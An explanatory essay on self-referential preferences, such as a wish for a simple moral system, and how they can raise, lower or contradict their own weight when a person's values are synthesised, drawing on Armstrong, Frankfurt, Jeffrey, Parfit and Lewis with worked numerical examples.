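# Self-referential preferences: how wanting a simple moral system can reinforce or undermine itself

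## Preferences about preferences, and two kinds of loop

People have preferences about which preferences they should have, or how much each should count. A smoker may wish not to want cigarettes, and a shy person may wish to enjoy company more. Philosophers and economists call these second-order preferences or meta-preferences. Most concern some other preference, but a few also apply to themselves. For example, the wish for all of one's values to be simple is itself a simple value.

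A preference that helps to set its own importance may grow without good reason, cancel itself, or leave no consistent answer. Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at the University of Oxford, ran into such preferences in 2018 and 2019 while looking for a way to combine one person's conflicting preferences into a single goal for an AI system.

### Orderings and utility functions

*Recognising the importance of preference change* (Franklin, Ashton and colleagues, 2022) reports that psychologists distinguish a preference, which compares alternatives, from a desire, which has a single object. The alternatives need to be stated precisely. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, nobody prefers coffee to tea as such. A customer may prefer drinking coffee to drinking tea, and a merchant may prefer stocking coffee to stocking tea.

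The usual formal treatment, which *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume II* follows, starts from one relation. Write A ≥ B when a person holds A to be at least as good as B. The person prefers A to B, written A > B, if A ≥ B holds and B ≥ A does not. If both hold, the person is indifferent between them. The relation is an ordering if it meets two conditions:

- It is complete: for any two options, A ≥ B or B ≥ A or both. The person has some view on every pair.
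- It is transitive: if A ≥ B and B ≥ C, then A ≥ C.

A utility function gives every option a number, with higher numbers for preferred options. According to the philosopher Ralph Wedgwood, the number measures how strongly an agent prefers some prospects to others. Strength matters when preferences conflict, because a ranking alone doesn't show whether a preference is mild or strong.

### The smoker who wishes not to want to smoke

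The cognitive scientist Keith Stanovich uses smoking to explain meta-preferences. In a passage from his book *Rationality and the Reflective Mind*, quoted in the post *Stanovich on CEV*, a smoker says: "I would prefer to prefer not to smoke." (CEV stands for coherent extrapolated volition, a proposal to base an AI system's goals on what people would want after reflection.) The smoker's first-order preference is to smoke, and his second-order preference is to prefer not to. Stanovich then adds a third level, at which another smoker, John, can ask himself whether his wish to be rid of the craving matters more to him than the craving itself. If it does, he has more reason to see a doctor or keep out of smoky bars. If the craving matters more, the wish may fade over the years.

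Harry Frankfurt brought second-order desires, or desires about one's own desires, into modern philosophy in 1971. He thought that they set persons apart from other creatures, and he called a creature without them a wanton. MIT lecture notes on his argument compare two drug addicts. The unwilling addict wants the drug and wants not to want it. The wanton addict may also want both to take the drug and to avoid it, but has no preference about which desire prevails. Critics soon asked what gives a second-order desire its authority, since if it comes from a third-order desire, that desire would need a source of authority too, and so on.

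Richard Jeffrey turned the idea into a piece of decision theory in "Preference among Preferences", which The Journal of Philosophy (1974) published that July. His proposal was to let preferences themselves be among the things that a person ranks. Write S for smoking and N for not smoking. The unhappy smoker then has two preferences:

S > N

(N > S) > (S > N)

The first line ranks two actions. The second ranks two states of mind, and the smoker would rather be in the one they are not in. The two lines don't contradict each other because they compare different things.

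Amartya Sen reached a similar idea through economics. In *Rational Fools*, Sen (1977) criticized the habit of using one preference ordering to represent a person's interests, their welfare, their idea of what should be done and their actual choices. "Can one preference ordering do all these things?" he asked, as quoted in the blog post *Sen on Economic Rationality* (2006). He proposed letting people rank the orderings themselves. Three options can be ordered in six ways if there are no ties. A person can have views about which of the six it would be best to have, and may condemn the one they act on.

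Economists have since tried to make this exact. *Revealed Meta-Preferences* (Silva-Leander, 2011) formalised part of Sen's critique, and *A Representation of Preference over Preferences and the Act of Choosing* (Ji, 2025) gave axioms for an agent who values the act of willingly giving up one thing for another.

### Bacon, slimness and the weighing of preferences

Knowing that a smoker disowns a craving is not enough to determine what the smoker wants overall. That also requires numerical weights for the preferences, or some equivalent. Armstrong proposed a scheme for this in his 2018 post *Resolving human values, completely and adequately*, using the everyday example of a person who likes bacon and also wants to stay slim.

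The scheme uses two kinds of number. A weight, between 0 and 100, measures how far the person accepts a statement such as "I like eating bacon". An endorsement, between −1 and 1, measures how far that statement counts for or against another preference or a reward, which is a score for how well a way of living serves one concern. One reader of the post was puzzled by this division and asked why a value that the person has judged to be bad should get a weight of zero instead of a negative one. The weight is zero because a person who rejects a statement gives it no force. The person expresses opposition through negative endorsements from the statements they do accept.

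Synthesis is the procedure that turns all this into one ordering or utility function. In the simplest case it multiplies and adds. Suppose that liking bacon has weight 60, that wanting to be slim has weight 40, and that each fully endorses its own reward (the numbers here are invented; the structure is Armstrong's). The combined score is then

60 × bacon + 40 × slimness

Someone who always indulges gets 1 for bacon and 0 for slimness, a total of 60. Someone who never does gets 40. If eating bacon only at weekends gives 0.5 for bacon and 0.8 for slimness, the total is 30 + 32 = 62, so the compromise scores highest even though the procedure has no rule favouring compromises.

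Armstrong distinguishes two similar-sounding candidates for a third statement, with weight 70. "I want to be fat" expresses a preference for the opposite of slimness, so it can push the coefficient on slimness below zero, to 40 − 70 = −30. "I don't want to care about my weight" only removes a concern, so the coefficient stops at zero. Armstrong explained to the puzzled reader that this second statement would cancel a wish to be fat just as readily as a wish to be thin.

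Both people will eat the bacon. To tell them apart, offer them something else that the post brings in, a free and harmless liposuction that keeps them slim whatever they eat:

| Statement added | What slimness now counts for | Bacon, no operation | Bacon and operation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40 | 60 | 100 |
| "I don't want to care about my weight" | 0 | 60 | 60 |
| "I want to be fat" | −30 | 60 | 30 |

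The person who has stopped caring is indifferent to the operation, while the person who wants to be fat refuses it. A method that treated every objection to a preference as support for its opposite would give the indifferent person a goal they never had.

Meta-preferences work the same way, and being about other preferences does not give them extra weight. One of the post's examples is "Short-term values are less important". If this has weight 50 and endorses the liking for bacon at −0.4, the liking drops from 60 to 60 − 20 = 40, which only equals the weight of the wish to be slim. With a weight of 5, the same meta-preference would take off 2 points and change almost nothing. This fits the view of Franklin and colleagues, one of whom is Armstrong, that a weak meta-preference should not automatically override a strong first-order preference.

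### A loop of reference and a cycle of rankings

The arithmetic so far assumes that we can set the weight of the meta-preference first and then the weight of its target. This works for bacon, because a liking for bacon is not a preference about short-term values in general. It fails when the target also influences the weight of the meta-preference.

Suppose a woman has two meta-preferences, "My religious preferences should count for more" and "The preferences I was brought up with should count for more". Her parents taught her the first and her religion teaches the second, so each raises the other's weight. This is a reference loop, in which a preference affects its own weight, directly or through other preferences. Working out either weight requires already knowing the other. Her ranking of activities can still be consistent. For example, on Sundays she may prefer church to a walk, a walk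 to staying in bed, and church to staying in bed.

A ranking cycle is a different complaint. Suppose that a man is choosing between the coast, the mountains and a city for his holiday, and that he cares equally about cost, quiet and food:

| | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | Coast | Mountains | City |
| Quiet | Mountains | City | Coast |
| Food | City | Coast | Mountains |

If he compares the places in pairs and prefers whichever is better on at least two of his three concerns, he prefers the coast to the mountains (on cost and food), the mountains to the city (on cost and quiet), and the city to the coast (on quiet and food). No utility function fits these preferences, because the coast would need a higher number than the mountains, the mountains a higher number than the city, and the city a higher number than the coast, so the coast's number would have to be higher than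 itself. But all of these preferences are about places, and none is about his own preferences.

So either problem can occur without the other, and fixing one may not fix the other. Armstrong's weighted sum, for example, cannot produce a ranking cycle, because it gives each outcome a single number and numbers can always be put in order. (Pairwise methods need some further device to handle cycles.) But the weights in the sum can still depend on one another in a circle. The unhappy smoker has neither problem. The wish not to want cigarettes bears on the craving, but the craving does not bear on the wish, so the two simply conflict.

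The 2018 scheme blocks the shortest reference loops by setting every preference's endorsement of itself to zero. It does not block longer loops, and *Resolving human values, completely and adequately* acknowledges that values which refer to other values allow indirect self-reference.

### The wish for simplicity, and two tests for a remedy

In June 2019 Armstrong published a fuller research agenda for synthesising one person's preferences. It contains the version of the problem most relevant here. His procedure starts with a standard method for combining preferences, then lets some of the person's meta-preferences modify that method. He intended this to address two difficulties.

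One is a contradiction. A person may hold, with about equal weight, "I want a simple moral system" and "value is fragile and needs to be preserved". The second means that human values have many parts, and that simplifying them can easily lose something precious. The two preferences clash without either referring to itself, just as wanting bacon clashes with wanting to be slim. Simplifying a good deal while keeping the parts that matter most might be an acceptable compromise for some people, but not for everyone. Armstrong noticed in 2018 that some people who favour total utilitarianism, the view that one should maximise the sum of well-being, strongly prefer a morality that is 100% utilitarian to one that is 99.99% so. For them, even a small impurity removes most of the system's appeal.

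The other difficulty is what the agenda calls preference loops. These are reference loops, unlike the man's holiday problem. In Armstrong's account, "I want a simple moral system" is itself a simple preference, so it could reinforce itself. "I want complexity in my values" is also a simple preference, so it could undermine itself. Both effects depend on reading the wish as a rule about which preferences deserve more weight. If simple preferences deserve more weight, so does the wish for simplicity. If complex preferences deserve more weight at the expense of simple ones, the wish for complexity loses weight because it is itself simple. Claiming that the wish for simplicity undermines itself would require a separate argument.

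Armstrong's standard procedure does not solve these circular cases, because it requires each meta-preference to refer only to those below it. But in the last footnote of the agenda, he writes that meta-preferences could determine much more of their own synthesis, given a method that always reaches a synthesis and does not artificially boost some preferences through a feedback effect.

A method fails the first test if, for some realistic set of preferences, it never finishes, alternates between two answers or requires a weight to be both high and low. The second test is harder to apply, because deciding what counts as "artificially" takes judgement. Suppose a wish for simplicity starts with a weight of 30 and ends with 60. If the weight rose because the person also wants moral rules they can teach their children, the increase reflects something else they care about. But the procedure itself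 produced the extra 30 points if the weight rose only because the wish was repeatedly applied to itself.

A person can pass the first test too easily. On the podcast of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from advanced technology, Armstrong said that reflective equilibrium, the state in which a person's preferences and meta-preferences agree, is very easy to reach for someone whose preferences are completely flat or very simple. He thought the risk of losing valuable preferences on the way was much greater than any gain in elegance. He had therefore asked for more than an answer in his 2018 post. The result should not be disastrous by the person's current values, and a strong value should strongly influence it unless the person's other values firmly oppose this.

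## How a preference for simplicity acts on itself

Someone who says "I want a simple moral system" may want simple preferences to count for more when a synthesis combines everything they care about. Or they may want the finished system to be simple, regardless of how the synthesis produces it. One person can hold both preferences, but the two fail in different ways.

Suppose a man lives by several hundred short moral rules, such as "don't lie" and "don't open other people's letters". The weighting rule gives each of them more weight, but he still has several hundred rules. To get a simple system, he would have to replace them with a handful of principles, each of which might be harder to state than any of the rules it replaced.

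Armstrong's 2019 agenda admits the weighting rule into the synthesis but excludes the wish for a simple result, because he holds that a meta-preference about the synthesis should affect how it works, not what final form it takes. He doesn't elaborate, and this restriction fits poorly with an example he gives shortly before it, of philosophers who value the simplicity of the whole utility function. But caution is reasonable, because the weighting rule shifts the result by an amount that depends on its own weight, while a demand for a simple result has no such limit and makes every value that complicates the system a candidate for removal.

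Allowing the weighting rule still leaves a problem because the rule is itself a simple preference. Armstrong lists the opposite rule, "all simple meta-preferences should be penalised", among the self-referential preferences that his method does not settle.

### How the wish raises its own weight

Let b be the weight that the wish for simplicity has before anyone applies it to itself. Let k be the feedback, meaning the extra weight that the wish gains for each unit of weight it already has. Its final weight w must then satisfy

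w = b + kw

Take b = 0.4 and k = 0.5. The wish starts at 0.4. Applying it to itself once gives 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.6. Applying it again, now with a weight of 0.6, gives 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.7. The next values are 0.75 and 0.775, and each step halves the remaining distance to 0.8. At 0.8 the process stops, because 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.8 is 0.8 again. This is a fixed point, a weight that further application leaves alone. Rearranging the equation gives it directly, as long as k is below 1:

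w = b / (1 − k)

| Feedback k | Final weight when b = 0.4 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.4 |
| 0.5 | 0.8 |
| 0.75 | 1.6 |
| 0.9 | 4 |
| 1 or more | No limit |

With k = 1 the weight climbs by 0.4 each time, to 0.8, 1.2, 1.6 and so on. With k = 1.5 it climbs faster and faster, through 0.4, 1.0, 1.9 and 3.25. The equation still has a solution when k = 1.5, at −0.8, but each repetition moves the weight further from it. A cap on weights would stop the climb, but the final weight would then be whatever cap someone had chosen.

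When k is below 1, the feedback can only multiply existing support. If b is zero, w is zero too, so a person who doesn't care about simplicity at all won't come to value it through this feedback. The process also converges to 0.8 from any starting point. Someone who began at 2 by mistake would get 1.4, then 1.1, then 0.95, and continue towards 0.8.

Even the tame case can change what a person does. Suppose the same woman has a simple preference, "keep every promise", with weight 0.3, and a complicated one about when loyalty to a friend excuses breaking a promise, with weight 0.6. The wish for simplicity adds half of its own weight to every simple preference. If the wish stays at 0.4, it adds 0.2, which brings promise-keeping to 0.5, and loyalty still outweighs it. If the wish has first raised itself to 0.8, it adds 0.4, and promise-keeping reaches 0.7 and outweighs loyalty, even though nothing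 about friends or promises has changed.

It is also hard to say what k should be. People can say roughly how much they care about simplicity, but hardly anyone has a view on how much that preference should add to itself. k also depends on whether the wish is itself simple. "I want a simple moral system" is six words in English, but a full statement of it would have to include a way of measuring simplicity, which could take pages. If the measure counted those pages, the wish might get no bonus.

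The obvious repair is to apply the wish only to other preferences, so that simple preferences apart from this one get extra weight. This sets k to zero and leaves the wish at 0.4. Armstrong's 2018 ban on self-endorsement has the same effect.

The woman's 0.4 already reflects how much she cares about simplicity, so an additional 0.4 would count the same conviction twice. That is a reason for the exemption, even if it seems arbitrary for a rule about simple preferences not to cover all of them.

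### All-or-nothing values

The wish for a simple result raises different problems. The best example comes from population ethics, which compares populations of different sizes. Total utilitarianism uses one rule for every such comparison, which is to prefer the larger sum of well-being. The best-known objection is that this rule leads to the repugnant conclusion, that a huge population whose lives are barely worth living can be better than a smaller one whose lives are wonderful.

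The philosopher Joe Carlsmith sets out a short argument for that conclusion. Here it is with invented numbers:

| World | People and well-being | Total |
|---|---|---|
| A | 100 people at 100 | 10,000 |
| B | 100 people at 101, and 10,000 at 1 | 20,100 |
| C | 10,100 people at 2 | 20,200 |

B seems better than A, since everyone in A gains and the additional people have lives worth living. C seems better than B, since it has the same number of people, a higher total, a higher average and perfect equality. If "better than" is transitive, C is better than A, and further steps of the same kind lead to worlds with ever more people and ever less welfare in each life. Anyone who rejects this conclusion must reject one of the plausible steps that lead to it. Total utilitarians accept it because they rank worlds by total welfare.

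Armstrong writes in *Resolving human values, completely and adequately* that some people think total utilitarianism is vindicated by arguments that every rival theory has counterintuitive results. He disagrees with them. Some of them, understandably, find even a 99.99% version of the theory much less appealing. Someone who adds 0.01% of concern for equality still accepts nearly every uncomfortable verdict but no longer has a one-line theory.

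This gives the first argument that the wish for a simple result undermines itself. A synthesis weighs the wish on the same terms as the person's other values, which tends to produce a compromise. A compromise such as 99.99% total utilitarianism plus 0.01% something else is not simple, so weighing the wish in this way helps produce the kind of system the person wanted to avoid.

How much force the argument has depends on whether simplicity comes in degrees. Suppose that simplicity has weight 40 and the person's other values together have weight 60, and that four candidate systems satisfy them as follows (the figures are again invented):

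| Candidate system | Other values | Simplicity, all or nothing | Score | Simplicity, by degrees | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pure total utilitarianism | 0.3 | 1 | 58 | 1 | 58 |
| 99.99% total utilitarianism | 0.31 | 0 | 18.6 | 0.9 | 54.6 |
| Three broad principles | 0.8 | 0 | 48 | 0.6 | 72 |
| Everything, unsimplified | 1 | 0 | 60 | 0 | 60 |

If only perfect simplicity counts, the unsimplified system wins with 60 points and the purist gets nothing. If two points of weight move from the other values to simplicity, pure total utilitarianism wins by 59.4 to 58 and the purist gets everything. A compromise cannot win in either case. Nobody can measure a person's weights to within two points out of a hundred, so it is hard to trust a synthesis that swings from one extreme to the other on that difference. If simplicity comes in degrees, the three broad principles win comfortably with either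 set of weights.

Accepting degrees is therefore a good answer for anyone who can accept them, but it doesn't help the true purist. The purist's trouble comes from demanding perfection, though, and someone who insisted on a perfectly complicated or perfectly traditional morality would have the same trouble.

Armstrong worked through a synthesis of this kind in *Synthesising divergent preferences* (January 2019). He imagines a person with a vague preference for total utilitarianism, some egalitarian preferences, many judgements about particular cases from history and fiction, and a meta-preference for simple models. The person accepts the logic of the step from A to B but recoils from the repugnant conclusion. Armstrong gives total utilitarianism extra weight because of the meta-preference, since a person who likes simple models will find that step persuasive. He then combines total utilitarianism,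 egalitarianism and a third theory fitted to the particular judgements in one weighted sum.

The sum favours worlds with high total well-being and high equality, and it rules out worlds that maximise one factor at the expense of the rest. It is not a simple moral system. The preference for simple models only added some weight to one of the three terms, which is about as much as it can do under the weighting rule. Armstrong calls this only one acceptable way of doing the synthesis, and he admits that he chose which arguments to show the person, and in what order, somewhat arbitrarily.

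### A clause that the simplest system would omit

A preference for a simple moral system can also be a reason to drop that preference. Suppose a woman's morality has three clauses: reduce suffering, keep promises, and keep this system simple. If she measures simplicity by counting clauses, she can make the system simpler by deleting the third, without changing her verdicts on ordinary acts.

A preference for simplicity also gives the person who holds it a reason to keep removing clauses from her moral system. One clause is simpler than two, and a system with no clauses is the simplest of all. An empty system ranks every outcome equally and gives her no reason to do anything.

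Deleting the clause about simplicity does less damage than one might expect. In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) considered a similar case involving the Self-interest Theory, which holds, roughly, that each of us has most reason to do whatever makes our own life go best. He imagined a world in which nobody could deceive anyone else. People there might do better for themselves if they sincerely believed it rational to keep promises even when doing so was worse for them. The Self-interest Theory would then give everyone a reason to stop believing it. Parfit called such a theory self-effacing but denied that it was self-defeating. People who followed it to the point of giving it up would each be better off, which was the theory's whole aim.

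The wish for a simple result is similar. The woman wants her moral system to be simple, and it can be simple without a clause about simplicity. Deleting the clause would defeat her purpose only if it later made the system more complicated. That could happen, because without the clause she has less reason to resist new exceptions, and in ten years she may have forty clauses. Whether to keep it is a practical question that depends on whether she is the sort of person who would keep adding exceptions without it.

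A later paper, *What are the Problems (if any) of Self-Effacing Moral Theories?*, defends such theories against several objections, including that they involve self-deception. That objection has little force here, because the woman can remember why she deleted the clause and need not believe anything false.

The empty system is a more serious problem, and Parfit's distinction doesn't help with it. If she empties her morality, she gets simplicity but loses everything the morality was for. She needs to limit the scope of the wish again, so that it applies to how she organises her other values and doesn't let her delete them. The wish then becomes a preference for the simplest system among those that do justice to her other values. The empty system does justice to none of them, so she never has to consider how simple it is. She also has no reason to count the wish as a clause, since it is now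 an instruction for choosing a system rather than part of the system. But the wish has less influence than before, because it now decides only between systems that are otherwise acceptable.

### Simplicity by discarding values

"Doing justice" to a value is a vague standard, and a person who wants simplicity has a motive to interpret it loosely. Armstrong described this danger in 2015, in *An overall schema for the friendly AI problems*. Someone might seek reflective equilibrium by repeatedly revising their moral views to remove inconsistencies, stopping when they no longer feel any urge to change anything. Armstrong calls this stopping point self-referential, because the person uses only their current morality, not the views they started with, to judge whether that morality is finished.

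Armstrong then considers the mistakes that any long process of revision will include, through carelessness, confusion or the limits of human brains. If a mistake leaves the person's views in conflict, the conflict will keep bothering them, so they may still correct it. But if a mistake happens to produce a consistent morality, the process ends and the mistake stays. His example is someone trying to reconcile a belief in preserving human cultures with a belief in individual freedom, which are hard to balance. Dropping one of the two beliefs at any point would make the task much easier, and the missing value would be unlikely to come back.

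A wish for simplicity makes this more likely because it makes the easy way out attractive. This is also a third reason to think the wish undermines itself. Most people who want a simple moral system want a simple version of what they already value. If they get simplicity by discarding what they value, they end up with a simple version of something else, and they may also discard their reason for wanting simplicity. For example, a man may want simple rules so that he can treat his children fairly. If he then drops fairness because the rules are simpler without it, he has given up his reason for wanting simple rules.

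Readers of the 2015 post disagreed about whether inconsistency is what makes people lose values. One argued that dropping a value doesn't make a person consistent, because the new morality conflicts with the original one, and that good revision would express old values in better terms. Later in the discussion, the same line of thought led to another way of losing values. Westerners have mostly stopped honouring their ancestors because it takes effort and the dead can't object, although the practice conflicts with little else they believe.

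Another reader suggested forbidding any loss of complexity, so that a morality would have to develop like a body of law rather than like the Ten Commandments. Armstrong replied that he had once proposed something similar, requiring the outcome to be about as complex as human values. A third reader doubted that anyone can tell "more consistent" from "less complex". If a person applies one set of moral rules to people of one race and another set to everyone else, merging the two sets makes the morality simpler, and few would call that a loss.

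This last case seems to rule out a flat ban on simplifying, but it doesn't provide a test for telling improvements from losses. In *Synthesising divergent preferences*, Armstrong doubts there is a clear boundary between good and bad simplicity. Because he thinks losing values is far worse than a little inefficiency, he prefers to keep weak preferences at a low weight and almost never delete them.

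One reader objected that long lists have their own dangers. In a sum of a thousand weak preferences, a single one with an unnoticed error that gives a million points to something worthless will outweigh the other 999. Armstrong agreed, and said that keeping every preference was necessary but not sufficient.

Some of these losses depend on the language in which the person measures simplicity. "Treat people with respect" is short in ordinary English, but it would be very long in a vocabulary restricted to pleasure and pain, if anyone could write it at all. A person who measures simplicity in that restricted vocabulary will feel pressure to drop respect, even though keeping it would add only a few words in ordinary English.

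A person who can choose any vocabulary, though, can make any system simple. The woman in the earlier example could coin the word "glim" for everything she now values, in all its detail, and say that her morality is "maximise glim". So she has to choose the language before she judges which system is simplest, and her reasons for choosing it can't depend on which system it favours.

Philosophers of science face the same choice of measure. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simplicity in the Philosophy of Science*, one common approach looks at how simple a theory represents nature as being, but this still requires deciding what to count. *Parsimony in Theories of Welfare* (2021) asks whether hedonists, who think that only pleasure is good for people, should expect the world to contain fewer pleasures because that would mean fewer items of value. Presumably they shouldn't,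 so perhaps only the number of kinds of thing counts against a theory, not the number of examples of each kind. But a person who values friendship, knowledge and pleasure can call these three kinds of good or three examples of one kind, and how simple their morality is depends on which description they choose.

### What self-support is worth

A moral system can be fully consistent with its own standards after losing half its values, and so can a preference for simplicity that has doubled its own weight. Such consistency may still count in a view's favor. The clearest treatment of that question comes from the theory of evidence. In *Immodest Inductive Methods* (1971), the philosopher David Lewis asked how to choose an inductive method, meaning a systematic way of setting degrees of belief from evidence. We would like the most accurate method, but estimating a method's accuracy requires a method,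 and different methods yield different estimates. Lewis compared this to consumer magazines that rank consumer magazines, so that readers would have to know which to read in order to find out which to read.

Lewis called a method immodest if someone who uses it to estimate the accuracy of every available method finds none more accurate than that method. Immodesty doesn't prove that a method is good. Lewis concluded that it is "too easy to come by", borrowing the example of a fortune-teller who checks whether her crystal ball is reliable by looking into it, and sees the answer "Yes".

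But he also thought that a method without immodesty can't be stably trusted. Someone who trusts a method and wants accuracy above all should switch to a rival if the method itself implies that the rival is more accurate. Immodesty is therefore necessary for stable trust but not sufficient, and we need other grounds for choosing between immodest methods.

Lewis then applied the condition to a family of methods devised by the philosopher Rudolf Carnap. Each method adds λ imaginary observations to the real ones, divided equally among the possible outcomes. Suppose an urn holds red and white balls and the first ball drawn is red. With λ = 2, there is one imaginary ball of each colour, so two of the three balls counted are red and the probability that the next is red is 2/3. With λ = 0, there are no imaginary balls, so the only ball counted is red and the probability that the next is red is 1.

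Using a measure of accuracy from Carnap, Lewis proved that exactly one method in the family is immodest on any given sample. When the sample is empty or contains only one kind of thing, that method is λ = 0, which no sensible person would adopt. The philosopher Stephen Spielman proposed a small change to the measure, so that estimates of accuracy would ignore circumstances the evidence had already ruled out. *Spielman and Lewis on Inductive Immodesty* (Lewis 1974) reports Spielman's proof that, with this change, every method in the family is immodest on any evidence. So depending on the measure, either only one method supports itself, and it may be an absurd one, or all of them do.

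The wish for simplicity is in much the same position. Whether it supports itself depends on how one measures simplicity, and many sillier preferences support themselves just as well. For example, a preference for giving extra weight to ideas one has in the bath supports itself if one formed it in the bath. The other half of Lewis's argument also partly applies. A weighting rule that lowered its own weight would be awkward to rely on. This is a problem for the wish for complexity, which is itself simple and so would lower its own weight. An ordinary preference, such as a liking for bacon, doesn't need to support itself, because it is not a rule about which preferences count.

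Parfit denied that an acceptable theory must recommend belief in itself. He thought we could hope, but not assume, that the best theory would do so. This is compatible with Lewis's view, because Lewis was discussing methods whose only purpose is accuracy. A theory of what to do has other purposes, and a person can sometimes serve them better by believing something else. The wish for simplicity, in its restricted form, is closer to Parfit's case, because the woman can achieve its purpose whether or not her finished system includes that wish.

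Occam's razor is the principle that the simpler of two hypotheses is more likely to be true when both fit the evidence equally well. In *A Priori*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on rationality and AI, notes that the razor's past success doesn't favor it over a rival principle, on which the razor works until 8 October 2007 and then fails, because both fit the past equally well. The only objection to the rival is that it is more complicated, and that objection relies on the razor. He concludes that there seems to be no way to justify the razor except by appeal to the razor itself.

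Yudkowsky nonetheless keeps using Occam's razor. Elsewhere he distinguishes examining a principle with one's best reasoning, which is unavoidable, from treating the principle as beyond question. The razor has a record of predictions, and that record could have been bad. By contrast, suppose a sheet of paper reads "Everything on this sheet is true" and "A helium atom has a mass of 20 grams." The first sentence endorses everything on the sheet, including itself, but it is no evidence about the mass of helium.

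The step from 0.4 to 0.8 is more like the sheet of paper. Once someone has fixed a measure on which the wish counts as simple, applying the wish to itself can only raise its weight, whatever the facts of her life. For real evidence, she could ask whether she has kept simple rules better than complicated ones, or whether complicated rules have given her room to make excuses. What she found would raise or lower b.

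The role of simplicity in science might also lend some support to preferring simple moral theories. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, philosophers widely presume that simpler theories are preferable, often without saying so and sometimes as a self-evident principle. Michael Huemer argued in 2009 that the reasons for preferring simpler theories in science do not apply in philosophy. Bradley (2018), in *Philosophers Should Prefer Simpler Theories*, replied that they do. If Bradley is right and there are moral truths to discover, a moral theory's simplicity is some evidence that it is true, but that does not justify counting someone's fondness for simplicity twice.

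In science, Carlsmith observes, we prefer a smooth curve through the data because we expect it to predict better. He asks why people who think there are no moral truths should bring this preference to ethics, where they would have nothing to predict. One reply is that people like their values to be orderly. Carlsmith grants that they may, but order is then one thing they want among many, and he finds it less compelling than suffering, death and joy.

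Carlsmith also argues that simplicity can't be defended on the same grounds as consistency. Nobody can both buy a suit and not buy it, whatever their preferences, but a person can live by a complicated morality. Some people care about simplicity much more than Carlsmith does, and a faithful synthesis would give it the weight they give it. For the woman with the promises and the loyal friend, that weight is 0.4, and loyalty outweighs it.

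## Preferences that defeat or contradict themselves

If a woman means "I want complexity in my values" as a weighting rule, the wish lowers its own weight, because it is itself simple. Let b again be its weight before anyone applies it to itself, and let k now be the weight it loses for each unit of weight it has. Its final weight w must satisfy

w = b − kw

With b = 0.4 and k = 0.5, the first application subtracts 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2, leaving a weight of 0.2. At that lower weight, the wish subtracts only 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1 from the original 0.4, which gives 0.3. The next values are 0.25 and 0.275, and the sequence settles near 0.267.

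With k = 1, the first application subtracts the whole 0.4, so the wish's weight falls to 0. A wish with no weight imposes no penalty, so the next application returns the weight to 0.4, and it alternates between 0.4 and 0 for ever. The equation still has a solution at 0.2, because 0.4 − 0.2 = 0.2, so a consistent answer can exist even when repeated application never reaches it. Rearranging the equation gives the solution directly as w = b / (1 + k).

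| k | Solution when b = 0.4 | Result of repeated application |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.4 | Stays at 0.4 |
| 0.5 | 0.267 | Settles at the solution |
| 1 | 0.2 | Alternates between 0.4 and 0 |
| 1.5 | 0.16 | Swings ever wider: 0.4, −0.2, 0.7, −0.65 |

Unlike the wish for simplicity, which had no acceptable final weight once k reached 1, the wish for complexity always has one, and it stays above zero however large k is.

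The reduction can still change a verdict. Suppose the woman gives weight 0.5 to the simple rule "keep every promise" and 0.35 to a complicated set of exceptions, and the wish lowers the weight of every simple preference by half of the wish's own weight. If the wish has weight 0.4, the rule falls to 0.3 and the exceptions outweigh it. If the wish is reduced to 0.267, the rule falls only to 0.367 and still outweighs the exceptions.

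None of this happens if she wants the finished system to be complicated and doesn't mind how the weights come out. Adding the clause "keep this system complicated" makes a moral system slightly more complicated, so this version of her wish gives her a reason to keep the clause.

### A preference that counts only if it does not

Some preferences have no consistent weight. One example is "Count this preference only if it is not counted." Strictly, not counting it is consistent, because "only if" never requires counting it. But a fair synthesis would presumably count every preference whose conditions are met, and under that rule neither choice is consistent. Counting the preference makes its condition fail, so it shouldn't be counted, while leaving it out meets the condition, so it should be.

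The liar sentence, "This sentence is false", has the same structure, with "true" in place of "counted". *Towards Conceptual Modeling Semantics* (2020) shows that if the sentence is true, it is false, and if it is false, it is true. Logicians have proposed many solutions, including Saul Kripke's, which leaves the sentence without a truth value.

The parallel with the liar sentence is imperfect, because nobody can make that sentence false by deciding that it is, while the designer of a synthesis can decide to leave a preference out. Doing so only requires breaking the default rule in one case. The contradiction is between that rule and the preference's own condition, so it disappears if either is given up.

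A designer who doesn't notice the problem may get no answer. Stephen Kleene proved in 1938 that one can always write a program in terms of its own code, a result that *On the Semantics of Intensionality and Intensional Recursion* (Kavvos, 2017) explains and applies. A programmer could therefore write a program that works out whether it will count the preference and then does the opposite. This program can't return either "yes" or "no", so it runs for ever.

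A sensible-sounding preference can have the same effect as the contrived "count this only if it is not counted". A man tired of second-guessing himself might say, "No preference about my preferences should count." That is itself a preference about his preferences, so if it counts, it excludes itself. If it doesn't count, and nothing else excludes it, the default rule makes it count again.

Counting preferences by degree helps with some of these cases. Let c be the fraction to which the synthesis counts a preference, and suppose the preference is to be counted exactly to the extent that it isn't. Then c = 1 − c, so c is 0.5. Armstrong thought in 2019 that explicit contradictions of this kind were probably solvable by some form of logical uncertainty, which means assigning probabilities to statements whose truth nobody has yet worked out. But someone can rephrase the preference as "Count this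 fully unless it already counts fully, and in that case not at all." If c is below 1, it should be 1, and if it is 1, it should be 0. No fraction works, because the required value jumps from 1 to 0 without passing through the values in between.

Choices can have the same structure. Gaifman (1999), in *Self-reference and the acyclicity of rational choice*, compares the liar paradox with one he calls the Irrational Man. In one version, a man can take either an empty box or a box with $100 in it, and he gets a further $1,000 if he chooses irrationally. If taking the empty box is irrational, it earns him $1,000, which makes it the better choice and therefore rational. But if it is rational, he gets nothing, which makes it irrational. His preferences about money are ordinary. The paradox arises because his payoff depends partly on whether his choice is rational.

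Gaifman proposes a principle of acyclicity that blocks such reasoning. He argues that the principle is part of rational choice and cites the paradoxes as evidence. Adopting a similar principle for preferences would prevent contradictions of this kind in a synthesis. It would also prevent the wish for complexity from being applied to itself, even though that loop has a valid answer at 0.267.

### The smoker as a liar

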